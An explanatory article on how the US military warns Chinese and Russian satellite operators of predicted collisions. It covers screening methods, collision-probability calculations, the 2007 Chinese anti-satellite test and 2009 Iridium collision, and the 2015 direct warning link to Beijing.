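# United States collision warnings to Chinese and Russian satellite operators

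## How the US military predicts collisions and what a warning contains

Since 2010 the United States military has warned the operators of Chinese and Russian satellites (the companies, agencies or armed forces that control them) when it predicts that one of their spacecraft will pass dangerously close to another object in orbit. The warnings are free. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Frank Rose, a State Department official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Prague in the early 2010s that the military had sent 252 warnings to Russia and 147 to China in the previous year. The practice seems strange because the United States regards the Chinese and Russian armed forces as adversaries, some of the satellites work for those armed forces, and the data comes from a sensor network that also serves American missile defence. Some of the Chinese satellites are in danger from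 fragments of a satellite that China blew up in 2007.

The United States warns Chinese satellite operators of possible collisions partly because the debris could hit any country's spacecraft, including its own. In low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km altitude, satellites move at roughly 7 km per second, and two objects on crossing paths can meet at twice that speed. A collision breaks a satellite into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which can stay in orbit for years. China deliberately destroyed a satellite in a 2007 missile test, and an American and a Russian satellite collided accidentally in 2009. However, a warning gives the recipient some American tracking data, and how much that harms US interests depends on exactly what the message contains.

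### From observations to orbits

The military calls a predicted close approach between two objects a conjunction. To predict conjunctions, it tracks objects in orbit with the Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes, and lists them and their orbits in a catalogue. The smallest catalogued objects in low Earth orbit are about 10 cm across, according to a handbook for satellite operators that NASA wrote in close collaboration with US Space Command (NASA, 2026). The catalogue was originally meant to help warning crews tell satellites from incoming missiles, not to prevent collisions. It did this by letting a sensor find the same object again on a later pass.

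The sensors observe each object only intermittently. Analysts sort objects into priority categories and send each sensor site a list. The site works out which objects it can detect and fits them in around its other duties. Military needs come first, along with special cases such as human spaceflight. Bad weather, broken equipment and poor viewing angles leave gaps in the observations. If analysts have too few observations of an object that may come near a satellite, they can raise the object's priority or assign more sensors to it, but this takes time.

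The military fits orbits to its observations at two levels of accuracy. Major Duane Bird, who was then working on the warning programme at US Strategic Command, explained the difference in *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data* in 2010. The public orbits, which anyone can download, come from a simplified theory that computes a satellite's average path. The accurate orbits come from numerically integrating equations of motion that account for the Earth's uneven gravity, air drag, the pull of the Moon and Sun, the pressure of sunlight and the tides. The accurate method also produces a covariance matrix, a table showing the probable size of the position errors in each direction and how they vary together. The public orbits have no usable covariance matrix, so nobody can calculate a proper collision probability from them.

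Operators have used the public data to avoid collisions anyway. Bird describes one that reported having just moved its satellite away from a piece of debris based on that data. The military, worried that it had missed something, reran the case with its accurate orbits and found a close approach, but not one close enough to justify an emergency warning. Bird thought the operator had wasted the fuel.

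### Who does the screening

*Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons between the USSF Mission Delta 2*, by Wolff, Ramos and colleagues, traces the units that have predicted collisions. The 1st Space Control Squadron moved from Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado to Vandenberg in California in 2007. The prediction work was consolidated there under the Joint Space Operations Center, which sent the early warnings to China and Russia and was later renamed the Combined Space Operations Center. At Vandenberg, the 18th Space Control Squadron, now the 18th Space Defense Squadron, ran both the catalogue and the screenings until 2022, when the Defense Department activated the 19th Space Defense Squadron at Dahlgren, Virginia, to take over collision prediction. The 18th now calculates the orbits and sends them to the 19th about every eight hours, and the 19th checks them for conjunctions.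 Both squadrons belong to the Space Force and do this work for US Space Command.

The military has far more to track than it did in 2010, when Bird counted roughly 1,000 active satellites. An article in Defense Daily, written some time after the 19th Squadron started work in 2022, put the two squadrons' catalogue at 44,800 objects, including 8,600 satellites, and launches since then have added more. The military also tracks objects that it does not list publicly, about 6,000 in 2010. Some were secret, and others were pieces that analysts had not yet observed enough or could not match to a launch.

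The 19th Squadron's screening software first turns each orbit into an ephemeris, a table of the object's predicted positions and velocities over the coming days. It then draws an imaginary box around each satellite, moves the box along the predicted path, and generates a message whenever another object enters it. The sizes below come from the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026). TraCSS, the Commerce Department's new civil warning service, runs the same screening software as the military. Wolff and colleagues report that the two systems use mostly the same volumes, though the military uses an ellipsoid in the higher orbits.

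| Lowest point of a near-circular orbit | Days ahead | Radial (up and down) | Along the track | Across the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 5 | 0.4 km | 44 km | 51 km |
| 500 to 750 km | 5 | 0.4 km | 25 km | 25 km |
| 750 to 1,200 km | 5 | 0.4 km | 12 km | 12 km |
| 1,200 to 2,000 km | 5 | 0.4 km | 2 km | 2 km |
| Above 2,000 km | 10 | 24.5 km | 24.5 km | 24.5 km |

In low orbits the boxes are very flat because air drag is hard to forecast. With a small error in the drag forecast, a satellite ends up well ahead of or behind its predicted position, but at almost the same height.

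According to NASA, the squadron screens for collisions one to three times a day, using its own tracking data and any ephemeris the operator has submitted. An operator's ephemeris can include planned manoeuvres, which tracking cannot reveal in advance. If a Chinese operator does not share its plans, the squadron has to assume that the satellite will coast, and an undisclosed manoeuvre invalidates the prediction.

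An object in the box produces only a routine message. The military had much tighter criteria for emergencies, and in 2010, when they were met, it had legal authority to contact any operator, including one that had never signed an agreement with the United States. According to Bird, an active satellite in low Earth orbit qualified if another object would come within 1 km overall and within 200 m in the radial direction. For higher orbits, including the geosynchronous belt with its communications satellites, the distance was 5 km. In both cases the approach had to fall within the next 72 hours, which Bird admitted was not much time to analyse the data, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out.

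These figures date from 2010 and may have changed. The military now documents its screening process in a *Spaceflight Safety Handbook for Satellite Operators*, which it distributes through its website, Space-Track.org. The United States and China later disagreed about what counts as an emergency, in their dispute over Starlink satellites and the Chinese space station.

### What the operator receives

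The military also sends its warnings through Space-Track.org. According to U.S. Space Command, the site has over 180,000 registered users from more than 190 nations, all of whom can see the public catalogue. The military links each operator's account to a list of its satellites, and the operator can see conjunction messages only for those. An operator without an account can leave an email address and may get a minimal notice in an emergency. In 2010, some warnings took longer because a handful of governments had asked the State Department to relay them. These went to the American embassy, then to the host government and then to the satellite's operator, which used up part of the 72 hours available.

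The first warnings gave only the name of the other object, the time, and the predicted distance, in total and by direction. Operators complained that they could not tell whether a collision was likely or which way to move. They could only submit one manoeuvre plan after another and wait to hear whether each was any good, a procedure that Bird compared to the swimming-pool game Marco Polo. In July 2010 the military began to share fuller "conjunction summary messages". It then worked with an international standards body on the conjunction data message, the format that replaced them.

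Wolff, Poster and colleagues (2025), in *Conjunction Data Message (CDM) Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS)*, go through such a message field by field. Theirs is the civil service's version, with some additions of its own, but it builds on the same international standard, and the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS CDM Specification 001* (2025) includes the military website's format among those on offer. These are the main contents, with sample values from the specification (the samples do not all describe one event):

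| Field | Content | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time of closest approach | Date and time in universal time | 4 July 2015, 12:00 |
| Miss distance | Predicted separation at that moment | 437 m |
| Relative speed | How fast the objects pass each other | 15,031 m/s |
| Collision probability | Estimated chance that they hit | 0.0000037 |
| Identity | Catalogue number, name and type of each object | Cosmos 1408 debris |
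| Contact | Telephone and email of each operator | |
| Position and velocity | Where each object will be and how it will be moving | |
| Covariance | Likely errors in those positions and velocities | |
| Last observation | A rough window for the latest tracking data | |

The positions and the covariance are the valuable parts of a warning for the recipient. In the specification's sample, the position errors are about 5 m radially, 9 m across the track and 33 m along it. If the other object is debris, a foreign operator without good radars of its own has few other ways to get data this precise.

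The same fields can show an operator how well the United States tracks its satellite. Many operators know where their own satellites are better than the Americans do, as Bird acknowledged, so they can compare the American estimate with the true position. A single message would not reveal much, but an armed force that received hundreds a year could presumably form a fair picture of American accuracy in tracking its spacecraft. This is probably the most serious intelligence risk of the practice.

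The military withholds some information from its warnings. A message doesn't give the exact time of the last observation, which could help a recipient work out which sensor made it. It says only that the observation took place in the past 24 hours, the day before that, or some time in the preceding six months. Wolff, Ramos and colleagues attribute this imprecision to security. They also report that the military has never posted a conjunction message on Space-Track for an American defence satellite whose orbit is classified. The military knows about these conjunctions because, according to Bird, it screens active satellites against the unpublished objects too. A Chinese operator whose satellite was heading for a secret American one would therefore find no message about it on the website. Presumably the Americans would move their own spacecraft.

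American law also requires anyone who signs a data-sharing agreement to promise not to pass the data to third parties without permission. This promise offers little protection against a rival's intelligence service, and the blurring and the omissions probably protect the data more.

### What the probability means

Operators look first at the collision probability. Two objects in low Earth orbit usually pass each other in a fraction of a second. In that time both move in nearly straight lines and the uncertainty about their positions hardly changes, so analysts can ignore distance along the direction of relative motion and consider only the plane at right angles to it. In this plane, the possible positions of one object relative to the other form an elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. A disc represents the combined size of the two objects, and the collision probability is the share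 of the cloud that lies on the disc.

Wolff, Ramos and colleagues give the full calculation, a double integral of a Gaussian density over the disc. If the disc is much smaller than the cloud, the density is about the same all over it, and the integral shrinks to the density at the disc's centre multiplied by the disc's area, πR²:

P ≈ (R² / 2σxσy) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

Here P is the collision probability, exp is the exponential function, and R is the sum of the two objects' radii, with each object treated as a sphere. The predicted miss distance has components x and y along the two axes of the cloud, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the combined position error along those axes.

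If the operators of two satellites have not supplied real sizes, the military's software defaults to 5 m for each, so R = 10 m. Suppose the predicted miss is 200 m along one axis and zero along the other, and σ is 200 m on both. The fraction in front is then 100/80,000, or 0.00125, and the exponential is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Multiplying them gives a collision probability of about 0.00076, or roughly 8 in 10,000.

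Now suppose better radar measurements of both objects reduce σ to 50 m, while the predicted miss stays at 200 m. The fraction rises to 0.02 because the cloud is more concentrated, but the disc is now four standard deviations from the middle, so the exponential drops to e^(−8), about 0.00034. The probability is about 7 in a million, more than a hundred times lower than before. (The approximation is low by less than a tenth, because the density changes noticeably across the disc.) An operator who moves a satellite when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000 would burn fuel to do so in the first case but not in the second, though the predicted miss is the same in both.

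Better data can also raise the probability. If the new observations had put the miss at 20 m, with the same 50 m error, the probability would be nearly 2 in 100, and the operator ought to move. Very poor data can make the probability misleadingly low. With an error of 2 km on each axis, the original 200 m miss gives only about 1 in 100,000, because the possible positions are spread over such a large volume. The civil service's message has a field that flags such cases as "diluted", so that operators do not take a low probability caused by poor data as a sign of safety.

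The sizes are rough too. The default radius is 5 m for a satellite, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for a piece of debris. Because the calculation squares the radius, the Office of Space Commerce cautions that these defaults may overstate the risk for small objects. Above low Earth orbit, the military's system, as Wolff, Ramos and colleagues described it in 2025, computes no probability because the software cannot produce one for the ellipsoids it uses there.

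The squadrons only predict the approach. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) leaves both the decision to manoeuvre and the manoeuvre itself to the operator, and a Chinese or Russian operator is as free as any other to ignore the warning. If it wants to move, it can first send its plan to the Americans, who will check that the new path does not lead to another collision.

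One operator's experience suggests that the fuel savings in the worked example also occur in practice. In May 2010, two months before the fuller messages began, the military started adding the error in each direction to its basic notices. Within two weeks, Bird reports, the operator wrote back that the extra figures had spared it two manoeuvres. This is a single operator's claim, relayed by the programme's own officer, but it is consistent with the formula.

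## The 2007 Chinese missile test, the 2009 collision and the decision to warn every operator

### The missile test

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile from near its Xichang launch centre and destroyed one of its own satellites by ramming it. The target was Fengyun-1C, a weather satellite of about 850 kg that China had launched in 1999 and that by then supplied little useful data. The *Debris Cloud Catalog* on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages, lists its orbit at the time as between 843 and 863 km. The Washington Times (2008) reported that two earlier attempts had missed.

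China did not announce the test. The magazine Aviation Week broke the story on 17 January, and the Chinese government confirmed it on 23 January. A spokesman for the US National Security Council called such weapons inconsistent with the cooperation both countries wanted in civil space (Arms Control Wonk, *Chinese ASAT Likely Made Massive Debris*, 2007). China never explained why it had conducted the test. *The US Response to China's ASAT Test* (Mastalir, 2009) recounts that Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, raised the matter on his first official visit to Beijing and that his Chinese counterpart would not discuss it.

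According to The Washington Times, American intelligence agencies learned of the test days before the launch. It reported that the State Department wanted to try to prevent the test, but the Bush administration refused because it feared revealing what US intelligence could detect. The newspaper names no source for this account. Mastalir, an Air Force officer, confirms that Washington chose not to send a démarche (a formal diplomatic message) in the days beforehand, but he doesn't give the reason.

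If the newspaper was right, the administration chose to keep its surveillance secret rather than try to prevent the largest debris cloud on record. An attempt may have had little chance of success, since China had already missed twice and presumably wanted to hit its target. But less than four years later, the next administration was sending China the results of that surveillance so that China could protect a satellite from the same debris.

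### How much debris there is and why it stays up

The US military released orbits for the first 32 fragments on 18 January 2007. By then it had identified nearly 600, according to Johnson (2025), but analysts had to carefully match every radar observation to the right fragment before listing it. By 11 July the catalogue held 1,967 pieces, and the radars were tracking more than 2,300. Pardini and Anselmo compared the rise in catalogued debris to the rise over the previous 14 years of space activity.

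The count kept rising as analysts identified more pieces. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2023) lists 3,532 catalogued fragments by June 2023, with 2,747 still in orbit. More recent figures combine several tests. The Secure World Foundation (2026), an American research group, counts 2,773 pieces still in orbit from all the anti-satellite tests of the United States, Russia, China and India. Jonathan's Space Pages (2026) lists 2,655 pieces of anti-satellite debris in the upper part of low Earth orbit in April 2026. Fengyun-1C must account for most of both totals, so probably more than 2,000 of its fragments remain in orbit.

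These are only the pieces that radars can track. CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test* (2007), which the orbital analyst T.S. Kelso updated until 2012, cites a NASA estimate of more than 150,000 fragments larger than 1 cm. The catalogue therefore covers about 2 per cent of them. Nobody can warn operators about the rest, although a fragment of that size can wreck a satellite.

Debris in low Earth orbit comes down because the thin air at that height slows it. The deceleration from drag is

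a = ½ · ρ · v² · C · (A/m)

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed of the fragment relative to the air, C is a drag coefficient of about 2, and A/m is the fragment's cross-sectional area divided by its mass. As a fragment loses energy it sinks into denser air, which slows it more, and eventually it burns up. The density of the air falls off steeply with height, so a few hundred kilometres make an enormous difference. The United States destroyed a satellite at 525 km in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Debris in Brief* reports that the vast majority of the large debris had gone within a decade. At 850 km, NASA calculates, a Fengyun-1C fragment in a circular orbit will last anywhere from ten years to more than a hundred, depending on its A/m.

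Many pieces are higher than that. The collision threw some into elongated orbits that reached almost 4,000 km, according to CelesTrak. NASA gives a typical lifetime of about 91 years for a fragment whose orbit runs between 850 and 1,700 km.

CelesTrak predicted in October 2007 that about 6 per cent of the debris from the missile test would fall within ten years and that 79 per cent would still be in orbit after a hundred. But 22 per cent of the catalogued pieces had come down by June 2023, roughly what the forecast allowed for the whole century. The forecast was probably too low because CelesTrak had no data on individual pieces and divided the satellite's mass equally among them. This made each one 0.38 kg and about 10 cm across, with an area-to-mass ratio of about 0.02 square metres per kilogram. NASA now puts nine-tenths of the fragments between 0.03 and 0.63, so most are much lighter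 for their size than CelesTrak assumed, and the air slows them more. The lightest for their size will tend to fall first, though, so the rest should come down more slowly.

The debris is a problem for China too, because Fengyun-1C flew in the kind of near-polar orbit that many countries, including China, use for weather and imaging satellites. NASA found that in 2023 the satellite's fragments made up about 36 per cent of the density of catalogued objects between 840 and 860 km.

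### The first manoeuvres

American operators were the first known to have moved satellites to avoid the debris. The Washington Times, citing the Joint Space Operations Center, reported that the commercial communications satellite Orbcomm FM 36 manoeuvred on 6 April 2007 to avoid passing within about 37 m of the debris. On 22 June NASA moved Terra, an Earth-observation satellite, to keep it from passing within about 27 m of a fragment.

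CelesTrak puts Terra's chance of a collision at 7 per cent, 700 times the 1 in 10,000 at which the operator in the earlier worked example would move its satellite. Controllers tracked the fragment for about a week and then raised Terra's orbit by 1.3 km. CelesTrak calls this the first acknowledged manoeuvre to avoid the Chinese debris. Orbcomm had made one eleven weeks earlier, but it was probably not public at the time.

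A third supposed manoeuvre never happened. In February 2007 the news agency UPI reported that American and Russian controllers had moved the International Space Station to avoid a fragment. Kelso checked the station's public orbital data and found no sign of a manoeuvre. UPI later changed its story to say that a Russian spokesman had been describing general policy.

The Washington Times reported that about 800 satellites were under threat, half of them American. Kelso, who also counted dead satellites, found that two-thirds of all satellites with known orbits passed through the affected region.

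### The 2009 collision

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working communications satellite of the American company Iridium, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead satellite that had belonged to the Russian Ministry of Defence, at an altitude of nearly 800 km. Only Iridium 33 could manoeuvre, and nobody had told the company that a collision was likely.

The military did not yet warn every operator. The company could have checked the less accurate public orbits, but these produced far too many alarms. CelesTrak ran a free service that automatically compared the public orbits, and in one week in January 2008 it predicted 3,100 approaches within 5 km between Fengyun-1C debris and satellites in low Earth orbit. CelesTrak said these were just over 28 per cent of all predicted approaches, which implies a total of about 11,000 for the week. Without collision probabilities, an operator with dozens of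 satellites had no good way to tell which alarms mattered.

Many people had also thought that space was so vast that a collision was too unlikely to worry about. Chow (2011), in *Space Situational Awareness Sharing Program*, a brief for the Secure World Foundation, calls this the "Big Sky Theory". In her view, the Chinese test and the Iridium collision together ended this belief.

The collision produced fewer catalogued fragments than the Chinese test, and more of them have since come down. NASA's counts for June 2023 show the difference, with Russia's own test in 2021 for comparison:

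| Object destroyed | Orbit (km) | Fragments catalogued | Still in orbit | Share still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fengyun-1C (2007) | 845–865 | 3,532 | 2,747 | 78% |
| Cosmos 2251 (2009) | 775–800 | 1,715 | 973 | 57% |
| Iridium 33 (2009) | 775–780 | 657 | 260 | 40% |
| Cosmos 1408 (2021) | 465–490 | 1,788 | 158 | 9% |

Height explains most of the difference in how fast the debris has fallen. The two satellites that collided in 2009 were at the same height, but the Iridium fragments are generally lighter for their size than the Russian satellite's, according to NASA, so they have fallen faster.

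The test and the collision had together produced 5,579 catalogued fragments by January 2013 (Liou 2013), and almost 5,000 were still in orbit. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), these two events alone more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km.

The Chinese test was deliberate, so no collision warning could have stopped it. A warning to Iridium might well have prevented the 2009 collision, which produced more than 2,000 catalogued fragments that have threatened every country's satellites since. Iridium got no warning because the U.S. military had not taken on the job of protecting other operators' satellites. Distrust between rivals played no part, since Iridium was an American company with an obvious interest in moving its satellite.

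### From a pilot programme to warning everyone

The United States had been giving away some tracking data since 1958, when, according to Chow, the military began to publish orbits through NASA. In November 2003 Congress authorised a pilot programme to offer satellite tracking support to users outside the US government. The programme began in 2004 as Commercial and Foreign Entities, and Air Force Space Command opened Space-Track.org for it in January 2005. Operators had to sign an agreement to get analysis based on more accurate orbits than the public ones.

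Congress at first treated the programme as temporary. It authorised three years, then in 2006 extended the pilot to September 2009, and in 2008 to September 2010. On 28 October 2009, eight months after the collision, it rewrote the law altogether. The new text, section 2274 of title 10, appears in the US Code's *Space situational awareness services and information* (2010) and has no expiry date. ("Space situational awareness" is the official term for knowing what is in orbit and where it is going.)

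The new section allows the Secretary of Defense to give tracking services and information to any entity outside the US government, expressly including foreign governments and companies. He must first determine that this is consistent with US national security interests, and he may charge for it. He may also obtain data from the same entities. If one is reluctant to share data because it fears disclosure, he must tell Congress within 60 days.

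The military's later warnings seem to conflict with subsection (c), which bars the Secretary from providing services or information to an outside entity that has not signed an agreement, and makes no exception for emergencies. Chow reports that by September 2011 the programme had signed 17 agreements with companies and none with foreign governments, yet the military was by then sending hundreds of warnings a year to Russia and China. Either the emergency authority that Bird described came from somewhere else, or government lawyers did not regard a bare warning as a "service" under the section.

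Congress also barred lawsuits against the United States over tracking information that it has given out, "whether or not provided in accordance with this section". This protection matters because acting on a warning, or relying on a reassuring forecast, can harm an operator. Most predicted close approaches would have ended harmlessly anyway, so an operator might burn fuel unnecessarily. It might also trust a forecast that shows no danger and lose its satellite. Without immunity, the military's lawyers might have thought it safest to tell nothing to operators that had not signed an agreement.

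Strategic Command took over the programme from the Air Force in October 2009. It renamed the programme because partners felt that the old name made them sound like passive consumers of American data. According to *Nearly 400 satellite crash notices sent to Russia, China* (Clark, 2011), the military began emailing collision warnings to all operators in early 2010. Foreign operators no longer had to sign up first.

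President Obama's National Space Policy endorsed a practice that the military had already begun. Clark says that the warnings arose out of the policy, but he dates the first emails to several months before the White House published it on 28 June 2010. In the policy, the administration promised better "information collection and sharing for space object collision avoidance" and gave the State Department the leading role in coordinating parts of the international work.

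It also gave the warnings a diplomatic purpose. The administration committed to "transparency and confidence-building measures", steps governments take to reduce suspicion of each other without a treaty, and officials came to count the warnings among them. In a presentation on the policy, Buenneke (2011) lists close approach notifications as a bilateral measure alongside military and scientific exchanges.

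Chow found officials and commentators in Washington who worried about the cost to the United States of providing the service alone, about liability despite the immunity, and about revealing the orbits of intelligence satellites. Congress was also preparing to give three tracking programmes $92.6 million less than the Pentagon had requested for 2012. Still, nobody seems to have reversed the decision to warn all operators. Congress amended the law again in 2018, when it was moving towards a civilian warning service.

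### A warning that may not have arrived

In October 2010 the State Department learned that a fragment of Fengyun-1C would pass uncomfortably close to a working Chinese satellite, and it gave the analysis to China. The only detailed account is *US Warns PRC of Anti-Sat Debris*, a short report on the defence blog DoD Buzz. It doesn't name the satellite or give the predicted distance.

The Americans could not find out whether anyone had received the message or acted on it. Later that month, at a conference on space debris in Germany, a US military officer asked someone he took to be a Chinese army officer whether he had heard of the warning. None of the three Chinese at the conference admitted to knowing about it. They said they did not know much English, though other attendees had seen them eagerly reading the policy papers on offer.

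This doesn't prove that the message was lost. A Chinese officer at a foreign conference had good reasons not to discuss an endangered satellite with an American officer, particularly when the danger came from China's own missile test. Three delegates might also not have known about the message. But it could easily have been lost, because it had to pass through diplomats before it reached an operator. DoD Buzz quoted an unnamed expert who said that the United States knew very little about who in the Chinese military made decisions on space, or how, "if at all", the military worked with the foreign ministry. In the foreword to Mastalir's paper, Roger Harrison, a former ambassador, notes that Chinese foreign ministry staff openly admitted that they did not know why the army had carried out the 2007 test. The ministry may also not have known whom to call about an endangered satellite with only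 days or hours to spare.

China may also have received the warning but not believed it. Chow reports that foreign users of the American service worried about its links to the US military and about whether the data was accurate and credible. A Chinese operator without precise tracking of its own would have had trouble checking the warning, and would have had to decide whether to move its satellite based on what a foreign military told it.

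Frank Rose of the State Department said that month that the United States and Russia had dealt with each other over space for decades and that each generally understood the other's signals. "We don't have that kind of relationship with China," he said. The 2009 collision had helped restart talks with Moscow on space policy after a gap of almost six years. By the next summer Rose was looking forward to a Russian visit to the Joint Space Operations Center, but he mentioned no such plan for China.

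The U.S. State Department described an effort with Strategic Command to contact every spacefaring nation and collect reliable contact details for its government and private satellite control centres. Obtaining these details for China took years, and in 2014 Beijing asked to receive collision warnings directly.

### What the 2011 figures counted

On 13 June 2011, in Prague, Rose gave the first detailed public figures for the warnings. They soon became muddled. The text of his speech, *Defining Space Security for the 21st Century*, supports the following reading:

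| Figure | What it counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | Notices to Russia of close approaches between satellites | The past year |
| 147 | Notices to China of close approaches between satellites | The past year |
| About 677 | Notices to government and commercial operators concerning debris from the Chinese test | Since May 2010 |
| Over 100 | Manoeuvres in low Earth orbit after "those and other notifications" | Since the beginning of 2010 |

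Two press reports misstated Rose's figures. Clark described the 677 as warnings to American government and private satellite owners, as if they were the domestic counterpart of the Russian and Chinese figures. But Rose did not give the recipients' nationality, and he said that these notices were "due to Chinese ASAT [anti-satellite] debris alone". SpaceNews reported this correctly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Avoiding Space Collisions* said that operators had made all the 100-plus manoeuvres to avoid the Chinese debris, but Rose tied the manoeuvres to notifications of every kind. He used the same wording in a SpaceNews article adapted from the speech, so he evidently did not misspeak.

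The figures can't simply be added together, because a warning to a Chinese operator about a piece of Fengyun-1C might be counted in both the 147 and the 677. It might not be, though, since Rose described the Russian and Chinese notices as concerning approaches "between satellites", which, read strictly, excludes debris. SpaceNews took the 147 to be warnings about debris, and Rose may have been using "satellites" loosely, as people in the field often do. He did not say in his speech how many times the United States warned China about China's own debris, and the October 2010 case shows only that it did so at least once.

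The 677 notices come to about 12 a week. In 2008, CelesTrak had been finding some 3,000 approaches a week within 5 km for the same debris cloud. The two counts differ in method and year, but they give a rough idea of how much the accurate orbits and tighter emergency criteria reduced the number of alarms an operator would have to look into.

Chow attributes 126 avoidance manoeuvres in 2010 to the sharing programme. This is consistent with Rose's "over a hundred", which covered only low Earth orbit. Neither broke the manoeuvres down by country, so it is unclear whether any Chinese or Russian operator had moved a satellite because of an American warning.

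## China's request for direct warnings in 2014 and what came of it

### The route through the embassy

Until early 2015, an American collision warning had to pass through at least four other offices before it reached a Chinese satellite operator. Frank Rose described the chain to the Financial Times in November 2015, and Gizmodo's *The U.S. Now Has a Space Hotline With China* quotes his remarks. The Joint Space Operations Center in California predicted the conjunction and sent the warning to the Pentagon, which passed it to the State Department. The State Department sent it to the American embassy in Beijing, which gave it to a contact at the Chinese foreign ministry. The ministry then had to get it to whoever controlled the satellite, often part of the armed forces.

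According to Defense News, the Air Force could write directly to the vast majority of governments and companies, and only Russia and China got their warnings through diplomats. Rose (2020) recalls in *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space* that every warning to China went through the foreign ministry. If so, the embassy handled nearly three warnings a week in the year for which he counted 147.

General John Hyten, the head of Air Force Space Command, said in December 2014, "It takes a long time to get through that process. Sometimes too long." He did not say how long. The military's emergency criteria covered only approaches in the next 72 hours, so a diplomatic delay of 36 hours would have used up half the time available. Beijing is also 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so the two governments' normal working hours do not overlap.

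A warning goes out of date before it arrives, because the Americans keep observing both objects and better tracking can sharply change the collision probability, as in the earlier worked example. An operator who received only the first message, a day late, might use fuel to avoid a collision that the Americans had already ruled out.

Delay makes the manoeuvre more expensive too. A satellite can dodge by speeding up or slowing down slightly along its path, which changes the time it takes to go round the Earth. It then reaches the crossing point early or late, and the shift grows with every orbit. For a near-circular orbit the standard approximation is

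d ≈ 3 · Δv · t

where d is the shift along the track, Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the burn and the close approach. Suppose the operator wants a shift of 1 km. Two days ahead, it needs to change the satellite's speed by about 2 mm per second. With six hours left it needs about 15 mm per second, and roughly eight times as much fuel. Either burn is small, but a satellite carries a fixed supply of fuel and may have to dodge many times.

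### The request

In July 2014 the Chinese foreign ministry committed to supply email addresses for the Chinese bodies "responsible for spacecraft operations and conjunction assessment", so that the Pentagon could write to them directly instead of going through the ministry. It made the commitment in Beijing at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a regular meeting of senior officials from the two countries. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014) lists it as item 87. The two sides also agreed to keep discussing a Chinese point of contact for the more detailed data on Space-Track.org.

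Hyten said at a breakfast on Capitol Hill on 5 December that the next time the Air Force predicted a collision involving a Chinese satellite, it would send the data directly from its operations centre to China's. The Chinese had recently requested this. "It's a big deal because they asked," he said, according to SpaceNews. The warnings would contain the same information as before, without the military's more specific tracking data. Russia continued to receive its warnings indirectly.

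The request was news because the Americans had not known whether anyone in China read the warnings. China had never acknowledged one, according to Breaking Defense's *China Reaches Out To US For Space Data*, and the warning of October 2010 seemed to have been lost. The request also came at a time of political tension, after the State Department had accused China in August 2014 of another anti-satellite test, though one that left no debris.

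### What each side stood to gain

Dean Cheng, who followed the Chinese military's space programme at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, sent Breaking Defense an analysis of the request. He saw it first as a sign of the foreign ministry's weakness. No foreign minister had sat on the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, since the late 1990s. He thought the armed forces most likely wanted to cut out a useless intermediary because the data soon went out of date.

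Cheng expected China to use the warnings to avoid collisions and to check its own tracking. If the Americans warned about an object that Chinese sensors had missed, China would learn where its own gaps were, and perhaps something about American capabilities. He recalled that the United States had once listed European satellites whose existence the Europeans denied.

However, an analyst comparing American and Chinese orbits to check a catalogue can wait a week for the data, while a satellite controller can't. Since the request changed only how fast the warnings arrived, it suggests that China wanted them at least partly for safety. But the foreign ministry may have been passing on few of the warnings or none. In that case, the direct route gave the armed forces the data itself, which they could use for either purpose.

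Cheng believed the United States could hope to learn which Chinese organisations handled tracking data. He thought the data would almost certainly go to the General Armaments Department, the part of the armed forces then in charge of military space, and he doubted that China's civil space agency would get it. He wanted to know who outside the military would see it and how China would combine it with its own observations.

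He predicted that Chinese space officials would not communicate directly with the Americans in a crisis, and would do so "probably only minimally in peacetime, even with this new connection". Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation was more hopeful, and considered an open line of communication the most important result of the change. He contrasted China with Russia, as Rose had in 2010, and told Defense News that unfamiliarity with Chinese operations raised the risk of misperceptions and mistakes.

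### A link that was not a hotline

The direct link seems to have begun in January or February 2015, since Rose told the Financial Times in November that the old chain had been in use until "nine or 10 months ago". It ran from the Joint Space Operations Center to the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking. The Americans thus knew the name of the organisation at the other end, which answered part of Cheng's first question, but they could not tell from that who else saw the data.

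The press called the link a hotline. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space* said that the two governments were supposed to use it to discuss collisions and any plans that might affect each other's space operations. Rose later described the link more narrowly, saying that it gave China more timely warnings. In 2023, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said that American officials had talked about opening a line for crises in space, so that they would know whom to contact. According to Payload's *US Considers Space Hotline with China*, they had not yet raised the idea with China. These discussions support Rose's description, since the United States would hardly have needed a new line if the 2015 link had been a working hotline.

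The two countries had a hotline for general crises, but it seemed unreliable. When the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory in early 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Cheng had predicted this behaviour, though the incident did not involve satellites.

### The dialogues of 2015 to 2017

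To broaden cooperation beyond the warnings, the two governments agreed in June 2015 to hold regular talks on civil space and separate exchanges on space security. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., China Agree to Bilateral Civil Space Cooperation Dialogue* (2015) notes that they assigned collision avoidance to the civil talks. The State Department led the civil talks for the United States because Congress had barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific authorisation.

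| Date | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | First civil space dialogue | Beijing |
| May 2016 | First space security talks | Washington |
| 20 October 2016 | Second civil space dialogue | Washington |
| December 2016 | Second space security talks | Beijing |
| 30 November 2017 | Third civil space dialogue | Planned for China |

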